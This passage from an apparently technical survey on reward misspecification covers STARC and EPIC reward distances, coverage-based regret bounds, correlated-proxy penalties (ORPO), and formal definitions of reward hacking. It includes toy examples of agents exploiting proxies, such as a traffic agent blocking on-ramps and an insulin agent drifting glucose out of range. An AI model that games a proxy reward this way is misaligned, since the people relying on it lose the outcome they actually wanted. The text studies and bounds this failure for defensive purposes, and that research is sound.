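| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
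| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| VAL for shaping only | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

With the same norms, VAL had a higher correlation with regret than EPIC did in 40 of 42 cases. Both correlations also depend heavily on the choice of norms. EPIC's drops to 0.052 with one mismatched pair of norms, and VAL's is below 0.18 without normalisation.

Better norms also close much of the gap between the methods. DARD reaches a correlation of 0.861 when it normalises with the L1 norm and measures with the weighted L1 norm, which is higher than STARC's with L2. VAL for shaping only has the highest correlation, 0.876. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighted norm removes much of the effect of S′-redistribution, since it gives impossible transitions no weight. They also report that 8 of the 10 best measures use VAL, but these are only two different distances,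 each listed four times. A VAL reward is the same for every next state, so weighting by transition probabilities changes its L1 and L2 norms only by a constant factor.

The experiment does not test the theorems directly, because it measured the regret of optimal policies, averaged over the two directions, whereas soundness and completeness concern the worst case over all policies. The minimal canonicalisation required too much computation to include, and the researchers did not normalise by the gap between best and worst returns. A correlation of 0.856 leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. The results support VAL as a better default than EPIC when the transition probabilities are available, but they give little indication of how far to trust one particular distance.

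### Estimating the distance in a larger task

Skalse and colleagues also estimated STARC distances in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions. They trained a neural network to predict V^π for a random policy. They also sampled states and actions and replaced the sums in the L2 norm with averages over the sample. The true reward penalised distance from a target and large actions.

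| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0 | 0.90 |
| With a second, less important target | small | 1.26 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but their sizes are badly off. The shaped version is equivalent to the true reward, so its distance should be zero, but the estimate corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. Skalse and colleagues say that noise makes the estimates too large because the calculation sums absolute values. That does not explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too small. Errors in the learned values that differ between the two rewards would explain both results, because they make equivalent rewards look less alike and opposite rewards look less opposite.

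Such estimates may be good enough to rank candidate rewards, but they cannot support a regret guarantee, since an estimate of 0.90 could come from an equivalent reward. The paper's appendix also describes a reward that matched the true one on possible transitions and was random on all others. This reward would have tested the main advantage of STARC over EPIC, but the results table does not include it.

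### Cost, dynamics and the strictness of regret

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC needs value functions. Computing the values of a fixed policy is an iterative process, and they argue that it can take about as much work as finding an optimal policy. They find this somewhat contradictory in a method meant to avoid training agents. They also describe STARC's gain in correlation over EPIC and DARD as marginal.

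The objection is weaker when someone wants to compare many rewards in a small environment. V^π(s) is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times that π makes a given transition after starting in s. These weights don't depend on the reward, so one can compute them once and reuse them. In large environments, each reward needs its own learned value function, and the Reacher results show how large the errors can be. Skalse and colleagues suggest computing V^π in a different environment where this is easy. That still removes shaping, but it may not remove S′-redistribution, because changes that average out under one set of transition probabilities may not average out under another.

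The distance also depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Shaping the true reward R with Φ = 100 on B gives a reward at distance 0 from R when γ is 0.9. With the same reward values, the distance is 1.57 when γ is 0.99, because the shaping no longer cancels. A STARC distance of zero in one environment therefore guarantees nothing about an environment with different dynamics.

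Measuring the distance in the environment where the agent will work avoids this problem. Skalse and colleagues show that distances like EPIC, which ignore the dynamics, can be positive even between rewards that are equivalent in every environment. For example, suppose one action in one state can lead to either of two states. One reward gives 1 for the first outcome and 0.5 for the second, another gives 0.5 and 1, and both give 0 for everything else. Under any transition probabilities, both rewards favour policies that take this action more often, so they rank all policies alike, but the EPIC distance between them is positive.

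The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. They repeatedly use the fact that all norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, which is not true in infinite dimensions. One can still compute the distance in a continuous environment, but the proofs don't guarantee the regret bounds there.

Skalse acknowledges that the definition of regret is strict and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. For example, an agent that fully optimises the proxy that adds 90 for entering route B loses only 2 out of a possible 10, but the worst-case regret is 0.92. The worst case is a move from route A to a policy that takes B about 10 per cent of the time and C otherwise. Both have a proxy return of 10, so an agent optimising the proxy has no reason to make this move. The strict definition suits someone who does not know where training will start or stop, but it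 can rule out proxies that would do little harm if the agent is known to end up close to optimal.

### Uses in inverse reinforcement learning

Skalse developed STARC partly to study how well an observer can infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. One standard model assumes that the expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*). If this model is correct, an observer with unlimited data can infer a reward at STARC distance zero from the true one. If the expert instead acts optimally, the inferred reward can be at a positive distance from the true one even with unlimited data, because some rewards with the same optimal policies rank other policies differently, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

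Small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. If all rewards in the running example are divided by 1,000, the returns become 0.01, 0.008 and 0, and an expert with β = 0.5 takes each route about a third of the time. Reversing the sign of the reward changes these probabilities by at most 0.2 percentage points, yet the two rewards are at the maximum distance of 2. Skalse proves that none of the standard models of expert behaviour is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. Requiring rewards to have a minimum norm does not help, because shaping can increase the norm without strengthening the preferences.

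Skalse also proves that the standard models are not robust to even slight errors in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities. Even with a correct model, the inferred reward may fail in a new environment. For example, an observer who studies an expert with γ = 0.9 cannot distinguish R from its shaped version, but an agent with γ = 0.99 would treat the two very differently. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers a related case, in which the learner finds out where the reward will be used only after learning it. The learner cannot choose a STARC distance beforehand, because the distance depends on the unknown environment.

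## Average error on data and error under optimisation

Calculating the regret bound 2ε/(1−γ) requires the largest reward error ε, and calculating a STARC distance requires policy values under both rewards. Developers usually know neither for a learned reward. Training makes the average error small on a sample of behaviour, but an agent that optimises the learned reward can behave in ways that the sample doesn't include.

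Suppose the data in the running example come from a policy that takes route A 50 per cent of the time, B 49 per cent and C 1 per cent. The learned proxy is correct on A and B but gives C a reward of 1.5 per step instead of 0. Its average error on the data is 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 per step, less than 2 per cent of the average true reward. But C has a proxy return of 15, compared with 10 for A, so an agent that optimises the proxy takes C and gets a true return of 0 instead of 10.

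The largest error is 1.5, so the sup-norm bound is 30, three times the largest possible loss. The STARC distance of 1.94, out of a maximum of 2, would reveal the problem, but computing it requires knowing the true reward on C. If only 1 in 10,000 actions in the data were C, the average error would be 0.00015, but the agent would still lose 10.

Large errors in rarely visited states seem to be common. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, report that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They conclude that definitions that limit the largest error do not apply to these cases.

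### Multiplying the average error by coverage

A bound based on average error has to account for how much more often the agent visits a state and action than the data do. Let ν(s,a) be the share of the data at each state and action, and let p^π(s,a) = (1−γ)η^π(s,a) be the share of policy π's discounted visits. The coverage coefficient κ is the smallest number such that

p^π(s,a) ≤ κ ν(s,a) for every state and action

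holds for both the true optimum π* and the proxy optimum π̂. The constant K in EPIC's regret bound is similar, but it has to hold at every time step separately.

By the earlier argument for errors that cancel, regret is at most (η* − η̂) · (R − R̂). Overstated rewards can increase this quantity only where π̂ goes, and understated rewards only where π* goes. Writing e₊ for the size of the overstatement at each state and action and e₋ for the size of the understatement,

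J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ η̂ · e₊ + η* · e₋

Each occupancy measure is at most κν/(1−γ), and e₊ and e₋ add up to the absolute error |R − R̂|. If ē is the average absolute error on the data, then

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ κē / (1−γ)

An agent that always takes C does so 100 times as often as C appears in the data, so κ is 100 and the bound is 100 × 0.015 × 10 = 15. The actual loss is 10, which is 5 lower, because the bound doesn't subtract C's lead of 5 over A in proxy return. If the proxy reward for C were 1 per step, C would tie with A, the average error would be 0.01, and both the bound and the worst loss would be 10. If C never appears in the data, κ is infinite, and the average error on the data gives no bound on the loss.

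Reward models often minimise the average squared error instead. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the root-mean-square error then takes the place of ē, and the square root of

κ₂(π) = Σ_s,a p^π(s,a)² / ν(s,a)

takes the place of κ. For route C, the root-mean-square error is 0.15 per step and κ₂ is 100, so the proxy can misjudge the route's return by at most 0.15 × √100 × 10 = 15, the same figure as before.

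### Staying close to the data

A designer can limit κ by forbidding the agent to visit any state-action pair more than κ times as often as the pair appears in the data. The coverage bound still holds if π* is the best policy within this limit, so the agent loses at most κē/(1−γ) compared with that policy. The table shows how an agent that maximises the proxy behaves in the running example under different limits.

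| Limit κ | Share of A, B, C | True return | Loss against best allowed policy | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 49%, 1% | 8.92 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 98%, 0%, 2% | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 90%, 0%, 10% | 9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0 | 10 | 15 |

With κ = 1, the agent can only copy the data. With κ = 2, it can replace B with A, but C is so rare in the data that the agent can hardly exploit the error there. In 2016 Taylor proposed a rule of this kind, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base policy's behaviour. Setting κ = 2 corresponds to picking from the best half.

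Pessimism is a softer method. Instead of forbidding rare behaviour, the agent subtracts from each policy's proxy return a penalty at least as large as the possible error in that return. A policy's true return is then never below its penalised score. The agent picks the policy with the highest score, so

true return of chosen policy ≥ its score ≥ score of π* ≥ true return of π* − 2 × penalty of π*

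The regret is therefore at most twice the penalty of π*. The data need to cover the best policy well, but not the bad policies that the proxy might overrate.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves this for contextual bandits, in which an agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. An error that shifts the rewards of all actions in a situation equally cannot change the choice between them, so the proof first subtracts the average error in each situation. If δ is the root-mean-square size of the remaining error, the penalty for policy π is δ√(κ₂(π) − 1). The running example fits this setting if choosing a route counts as one action and the route's return as its reward. The proxy error is then 15 on C and 0 elsewhere, which gives δ = 1.49.

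| Route | κ₂ | Proxy return | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 1.49 | 8.51 |
| B | 2.04 | 8 | 1.52 | 6.48 |
| C | 100 | 15 | 14.85 | 0.15 |

The pessimistic agent takes A and loses nothing, and the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 2.98. For an agent that maximises the proxy, the corresponding guarantee depends on the coverage of every action that some candidate reward model might rank first. If C is one of those actions, the bound is 29.7.

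Pessimism requires a value for δ, which is hard to obtain. Lee and colleagues note that the learner must know the data policy and an upper bound on the error, including error from reward models too simple to represent the true reward. A worst-case bound may be so large that the agent hardly departs from the behaviour in the data.

### What no learning method can remove

Lee and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid the dependence on coverage. Suppose a learner has N observations, rewards between 0 and R_max, and M candidate reward models, the best of which has a root-mean-square error of b. For any coverage limit κ₂ ≥ 2, if b is small enough and N large enough, there is a family of problems within that limit in which every learner has an expected regret of at least

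(√κ₂ / 48) × (b + R_max √(log₂ M / N))

for some true reward in the family. With probability at least one eighth, the learner loses at least half this amount.

The proof uses situations with two actions, one of which appears in the data only 1/κ₂ of the time. In each situation, the rare action is slightly better or slightly worse than the common one. In half of the situations, weighted by probability, the candidate models can represent this difference, but the data contain too few examples to show which action is better. In the other half, no candidate can represent the difference, and it is spread over so many situations that the learner cannot work out from the raw data which action is better in each. The result therefore also applies to learners that choose actions without using the candidate models.

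More data shrinks the second term but not the first. But the number of situations in the construction grows with N, so the theorem does not rule out eventual success in one fixed problem. The constants in the upper and lower bounds also differ widely. With κ₂ = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the upper bound for an ordinary proxy maximiser is about 0.2, while the first term of the lower bound is about 0.002. The theorem shows how regret scales with coverage in the worst case, but gives little information about how large regret will be in a given application.

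In these hard problems, the unrepresentable differences all occur on rare actions, so the largest error of the best candidate is b√(2κ₂), and the first term of the lower bound is proportional to it. A learner with a reliable upper bound on the largest error can avoid the coverage factor, but the average error alone does not provide such a bound.

A small average error can mislead even when the data cover every action well. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the data include both actions often, yet the reward model with the smaller average error always ranks the worse action higher. The case has two equally common situations. Action 1 earns 0.125 more than action 2 in both situations, and both actions earn an extra 0.75 in the first.

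| Situation | Action | True reward | Frequency in that situation's data | Value from fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 25% | 0.3125 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.5625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 75% | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% | 0.5625 |

Both candidate models predict reward from the action alone. The first has the correct difference between the actions and a mean squared error of 0.28. The second, shown in the last column, has an error of 0.11, but its reward for action 2 includes the extra reward of the situation in which people usually took that action. Fitting the difference in reward between two actions in the same situation cancels this extra reward and selects the first model.

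In a simulated test without such extra rewards, fitting the rewards directly worked better than fitting differences when the data rarely compared the actions that mattered. In a test with answers from a Llama model, scored by three existing reward models, fitting differences reduced regret by 10 to 24 per cent with 512 scored answers per prompt. The advantage was consistent across the three reward models only with at least 64 answers per prompt.

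### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the average error with a correlation, measured over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy could be typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward over those states and actions is r > 0. The two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere.

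Let π_b be the base policy, and write J̄ for return multiplied by 1−γ, which is the average reward per discounted step. Let σ_R and σ_R̂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the base policy's visits. The theorem states that, for any policy π that visits only states and actions that π_b also visits,

[J̄_R(π) − J̄_R(π_b)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J̄_R̂(π) − J̄_R̂(π_b)] / σ_R̂ − √((1−r²) χ²) }

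where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ_s,a (p^π(s,a) − p^π_b(s,a))² / p^π_b(s,a)

This equals κ₂ − 1 when the data come from the base policy, so the theorem and pessimism both have the form of a proxy gain minus a penalty that grows with the square root of coverage.

To prove the theorem, we shift and rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy π_b, and call the results Z for the true reward and Ẑ for the proxy. Then Ẑ − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r² under π_b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π_b to π changes the mean of any function by at most its standard deviation under π_b times √χ². The mean of Ẑ − rZ under π is therefore at most √((1−r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

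In the running example, the 1 per cent of visits to C lowers the correlation to 0.29, although the proxy is perfect on the other 99 per cent. The policy that always takes C has a χ² of 99. For this policy, the theorem guarantees only that the return falls by no more than 20.1 from the base policy's 8.92, and it actually falls by 8.92, to zero. If the agent maximises the right-hand side of the theorem's inequality instead of the proxy, it takes A 93 per cent of the time and C 7 per cent. Its true return is then 9.32, a gain of 0.40 over the base policy, of which the theorem guarantees 0.22.

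The base policy scores 0 on the right-hand side. A policy that maximises this expression therefore scores at least 0, so its true return cannot be lower than the base policy's. However, Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guaranteed gain.

The factor 1/r might suggest that a weaker correlation permits a larger gain. In fact the guaranteed gain, in standard deviations, is at most √χ² × (1 − √(1−r²))/r, and this limit rises with r. The multiplier is 0.15 at r = 0.29 and 0.63 at r = 0.9. (The paper's main text states the direction the wrong way round, but its proof is correct.)

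### Which divergence to penalise

Developers of language models usually apply a KL penalty to differences in action probabilities. The theorem suggests penalising differences in occupancy instead, and using χ² rather than KL.

Small changes in action probabilities can add up over a long episode. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of an insulin-dosing agent whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the drug's price. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities cannot guarantee a lower bound on true return in general. For a chatbot whose whole answer counts as one action, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

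KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the agent does something, so it penalises extreme departures lightly. In the running example, always taking C has a KL divergence of log 100, about 4.6, and a χ² divergence of 99.

The exact χ² divergence is hard to compute in large environments, so ORPO, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, trains a second network to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures, and ORPO uses this estimate to adjust the reward.

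They tested the method in five environments, and in each one the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. In the traffic simulation, for instance, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. An agent that optimises speed alone blocks a motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions. In the language model environment, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

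The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
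| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent did worse than its base policy when trained without a penalty, but better when trained with the χ² penalty on occupancy. In the glucose task, the χ² penalty achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, while the usual KL penalty achieved none. In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty achieved only about 11 per cent, and a KL penalty on state occupancy did somewhat better.

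The evidence that penalising occupancy works better than penalising action probabilities is stronger than the evidence that χ² works better than KL. For the language model, the results with χ² and KL differ by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with KL. The researchers also chose each penalty strength by the true reward it produced, which a developer who has only the proxy cannot do. The theorem gives the right strength, σ_R̂√(1−r²), but computing it requires r and therefore some measurements of the true reward.

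### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) ask how bad the true return could be, given only the proxy and its correlation r with the true reward. Their agent maximises its return under the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy.

Any such reward, in standardised form, can be written as

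Z = rẐ + √(1−r²) W

where W has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let g be the policy's gain in standardised proxy reward. An adversary who chooses W can push its mean under the new policy down to −√(χ² − g²), so the worst-case gain in standardised true reward is

rg − √(1−r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The g² in the second term removes the part of the change in behaviour that follows the proxy, since W is uncorrelated with the proxy and cannot penalise that part. The new bound is the exact worst case, so no valid guarantee based on the same information can be stronger. For an agent that always takes route C, it limits the fall in return to 8.92, which is the actual loss, while the earlier theorem allowed a fall of 20.1. Maximising the new bound gives almost the same policy as before, with 93.5 per cent on A and 6.5 per cent on C, but the guaranteed gain rises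 from 0.22 to 0.43, which is also the actual gain.

A worst-case reward can be unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. The weights of the worst reward then show which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

The experiments compared the general version with ORPO in the same five environments. The version with known features was left out of the glucose and language-model tasks, where each reward has only one feature. The new methods had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive in true reward. Their better worst-case returns are partly expected, because they train on that quantity. A more independent test sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The general version had the highest average return and the lowest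 variance over a wide range of correlations. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features absent from its training.

Part of the improvement came from better estimates of occupancy. The original ORPO updated its second network only a few times per round, and the resulting agents still visited states that the base policy never reached. Training the network for longer made ORPO itself more robust. But the evaluation left trajectories with such unfamiliar states out of the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately. Correlation provides no guarantee on these trajectories, so the scores do not cover the largest risk. The network detected no unfamiliar states in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some.

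The method also needs a value for r. The researchers tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Choosing r this way doesn't require the true reward, but the guarantee applies only if the chosen r matches the actual correlation.

### A wrong model of the person observed

In inverse reinforcement learning, errors can enter before any optimisation begins, because the observer must assume a behavioural model of how people act on their preferences. Skalse points out that such a model is always partly wrong. For example, most models assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk, whereas people seem to discount hyperbolically and often care about risk. More data of the same kind do not correct these errors, because the observer misreads each observation in the same way.

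*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* gives an exact condition for inferring a reward close to the true one, using models in which people choose better actions more often. The inferred reward is always within a given STARC distance of the true reward if and only if the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward within that distance of the true one. These models therefore tolerate errors that are equivalent to a small change in the person's reward.

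Misjudging how noisy the person's choices are does no harm. Suppose someone takes each route with probability proportional to exp(0.5 × return), and the observer assumes exp(1 × return). The observer then infers returns of 5, 4 and 0 instead of 10, 8 and 0, up to an additive constant. The inferred reward is the true reward at half the scale, so the STARC distance is 0.

A wrong discount factor is far more damaging. The paper proves that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, and actions affect what happens next, no STARC distance below 1 can be guaranteed. The distance runs from 0 to 2 here, and a distance of 1 means an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards.

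The running example shows why the size of the error in γ does not matter. Suppose two people have γ = 0.9, one with the true reward shaped by Φ = 10,000 on route B and the other with the true reward shaped by Φ = −10,000 there. Shaping cancels at γ = 0.9, so they behave identically. At γ = 0.901 it does not quite cancel, so the value of B is about −93 under the first reward and 109 under the second. An observer who assumes γ = 0.901 must infer the same reward for both people, but their rewards are 1.99 apart at γ = 0.901. By the triangle inequality, the inferred reward is at least 0.99 from one of them.

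The same limit applies to any error in the assumed transition probabilities, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. For example, a reward of 10,000 for heads and −10,000 for tails has no effect on the behaviour of a person who believes the coin is fair, but it is worth 20 per toss on average if the coin actually lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time.

Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse. The paper proves that, for any behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, two rewards can produce arbitrarily similar policies even when the distance between them is almost 2, the maximum. Such errors arise even with a correct model, because an observer sees only a finite number of choices. In the earlier example with all rewards divided by 1,000, the observer would need to see roughly 200,000 choices to tell the reward from its reverse with reasonable confidence.

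All three results concern the worst case over all reward functions. The examples for discounting and transitions rely on enormous rewards that cancel out, and an observer who could rule these out might obtain a useful guarantee. The paper suggests restricting the set of possible rewards, provided the set still contains the true reward. There is also some evidence that errors are less extreme in practice. Skalse cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them.

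Another option is to learn the behavioural model from data. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the model and the reward in separate steps, and met significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an algorithm cannot learn both at once from a single set of observations just by preferring the simplest joint explanation, because degenerate explanations can fit the behaviour equally well.

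## When optimising a proxy lowers the true reward

Regret bounds limit how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising a proxy. A stricter requirement is that raising the proxy return never lowers the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that almost no proxy meets this requirement.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

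J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In the running example, R and the proxy 0.9, 0.9, 0 are hackable:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Route B | 9 | 8 |
| Route A with probability 0.99, C with probability 0.01 | 8.91 | 9.9 |

An agent that switches from the mixture to route B gains 0.09 under the proxy and loses 1.9 under the true reward.

A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or at least one of them is trivial. This holds for any transition probabilities, as long as the agent can reach every state.

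The geometry of occupancy measures gives a short proof. Project both rewards onto the directions parallel to the polytope, and scale the projections to length 1. Call the results u₁ and u₂, and suppose that they differ. Moving in the direction d = u₁ − u₂ changes the two returns in proportion to

u₁ · d = 1 − u₁ · u₂ > 0 and u₂ · d = u₁ · u₂ − 1 < 0

A policy that takes every action with positive probability lies in the interior of the polytope, so it can be shifted slightly in any direction, including d. A shift along d raises one return and lowers the other. A non-trivial proxy is therefore unhackable only if its projected angle to the true reward is zero, in which case the two rank all policies the same way.

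Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also holds when only policies with a proxy return within ε of the best are considered, for any ε > 0, and when only nearly deterministic policies are considered. In the example, a mixture of A with a small share x of C has a proxy return of 9(1−x) and a true return of 10(1−x). For any ε > 0, a small enough x gives the mixture a proxy return within ε of route B's and a true return close to 10.

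### Finite sets of policies

If the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, without mixtures, the same proxy and true reward become unhackable. The proxy ties A with B and ranks both above C, so it never strictly reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. Moving from A to B still lowers the true return by 2, but the definition does not count this as hacking because the proxy return is unchanged.

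Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the original reward function into one that reverses some preference. Two policies must have equal returns before their order can reverse, and the reward function at that tie completes the pair. In the example, raising B's reward per step from 0.8 towards 1.1 produces a tie with A at 1. The theorem as printed assumes only that two policies have different occupancy measures, but it needs at least three policies whose occupancy measures do not lie on one line. With only two policies, a non-trivial reward function either agrees with the original preference or reverses it.

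The example of a cleaning robot shows how easily a simplified reward becomes hackable. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

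In the second row, cleaning the attic scores higher under the proxy than cleaning both other rooms. In the last row, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher under the proxy than cleaning the kitchen, although the true reward is 2.5 for the attic and bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. Even the first pair becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards, whereas always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward.

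### What a yes-or-no definition leaves out

Hackability does not depend on how much true return is lost. The table compares hackability with the worst-case regret from STARC theory, which is the largest normalised loss of true return from any change of policy that does not lower the proxy return.

| Proxy reward on A, B, C | Hackable with R? | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.801, 0 | Yes | 0.001 |
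| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | Yes | 0.2 |
| −1, −0.8, 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | No | 1 |

The nearly perfect proxy in the first row and the reversed reward in the third are both hackable. The zero reward is unhackable because no change in policy raises its return, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid route C.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. Behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return is usually harmless, since an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to find it. They give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some tolerance, which would bring the definition close to a regret bound. They also suggest weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them.

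They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that people should check the resulting policies before using them. They also argue that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values. Both conclusions follow from the theorem, but neither shows that serious harm is likely, because under the same theorem even a proxy that is wrong by one part in a million is hackable.

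Laidlaw and colleagues also find the condition too restrictive. For correlated proxies, they count behaviour as reward hacking only if the proxy-optimal policy has a lower true return than a chosen reference policy. Suppose the agent in the running example takes route B, for a true return of 8. If the reference policy takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, its true return is 8.92, so the agent is reward hacking. If the reference policy picks each route equally often, its true return is 6, and the same behaviour is not hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rules out hacking under this definition by proving that the proxy-optimal policy does at least as well as the reference. Two rewards are unhackable in the stricter sense only if they agree on every pair of policies.

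### Proxies that leave something out

Designers often leave things they care about out of a reward function because those things are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising a reward function with any such omission eventually makes the true reward arbitrarily low.

In their model, the world has L attributes, such as a video site's advertising revenue, content diversity and effect on community well-being. People's utility U rises with every attribute. Limited resources restrict the attributes to combinations s with C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. The proxy includes fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. The agent changes the world gradually, and its proxy utility approaches the highest feasible level.

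The main theorem is that optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is closed and bounded. To prove this, take the state in this set with the highest proxy value. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees resources to raise an included one, which gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value. The highest feasible proxy value is therefore above anything attainable with utility u or more, so an agent that approaches it must end up with utility below u.

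In a version with two attributes, let c be clicks and w be well-being, with utility c + w and the constraint eᶜ + eʷ ≤ 2. The proxy is c alone, and the agent uses all available resources.

| Clicks c | Well-being w | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |

More clicks help at first, because c starts out low. After that, the loss in well-being outweighs each further gain in clicks, and well-being falls without bound as c approaches its limit of about 0.693.

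How far utility falls depends on how low the omitted attribute can go and on the shape of the trade-off. If well-being could not fall below −1, the agent's utility would end at −0.51, where it began. If the constraint were c + w ≤ 2, each extra unit of clicks would always reduce well-being by one unit, and utility would stay at 2 however far the agent increased clicks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition on the sets of states is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimised along a path on which utility keeps returning to a fixed level or higher.

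In a finite MDP with bounded rewards, the loss cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst returns, so it cannot literally be "arbitrarily bad". It can still be large, as the theorem describes, when the proxy omits a quantity that the agent can greatly reduce to make small gains elsewhere.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. One is to require the agent to keep the omitted attributes constant. If the proxy equals the true utility with those attributes held at their current values, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. However, nobody has a full list of which attributes to keep constant.

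Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly. The sensitivity of an attribute is the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses. In the first row of the table, the sensitivities are 2.72 for clicks and 0.61 for well-being, so clicks are a good target. At c = w = 0 the sensitivities are equal, and the agent should stop raising clicks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that always targeting the most sensitive attributes raises utility as long as the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. If an agent may destroy well-being for a negligible gain in clicks, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

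### Why true reward rises and then falls

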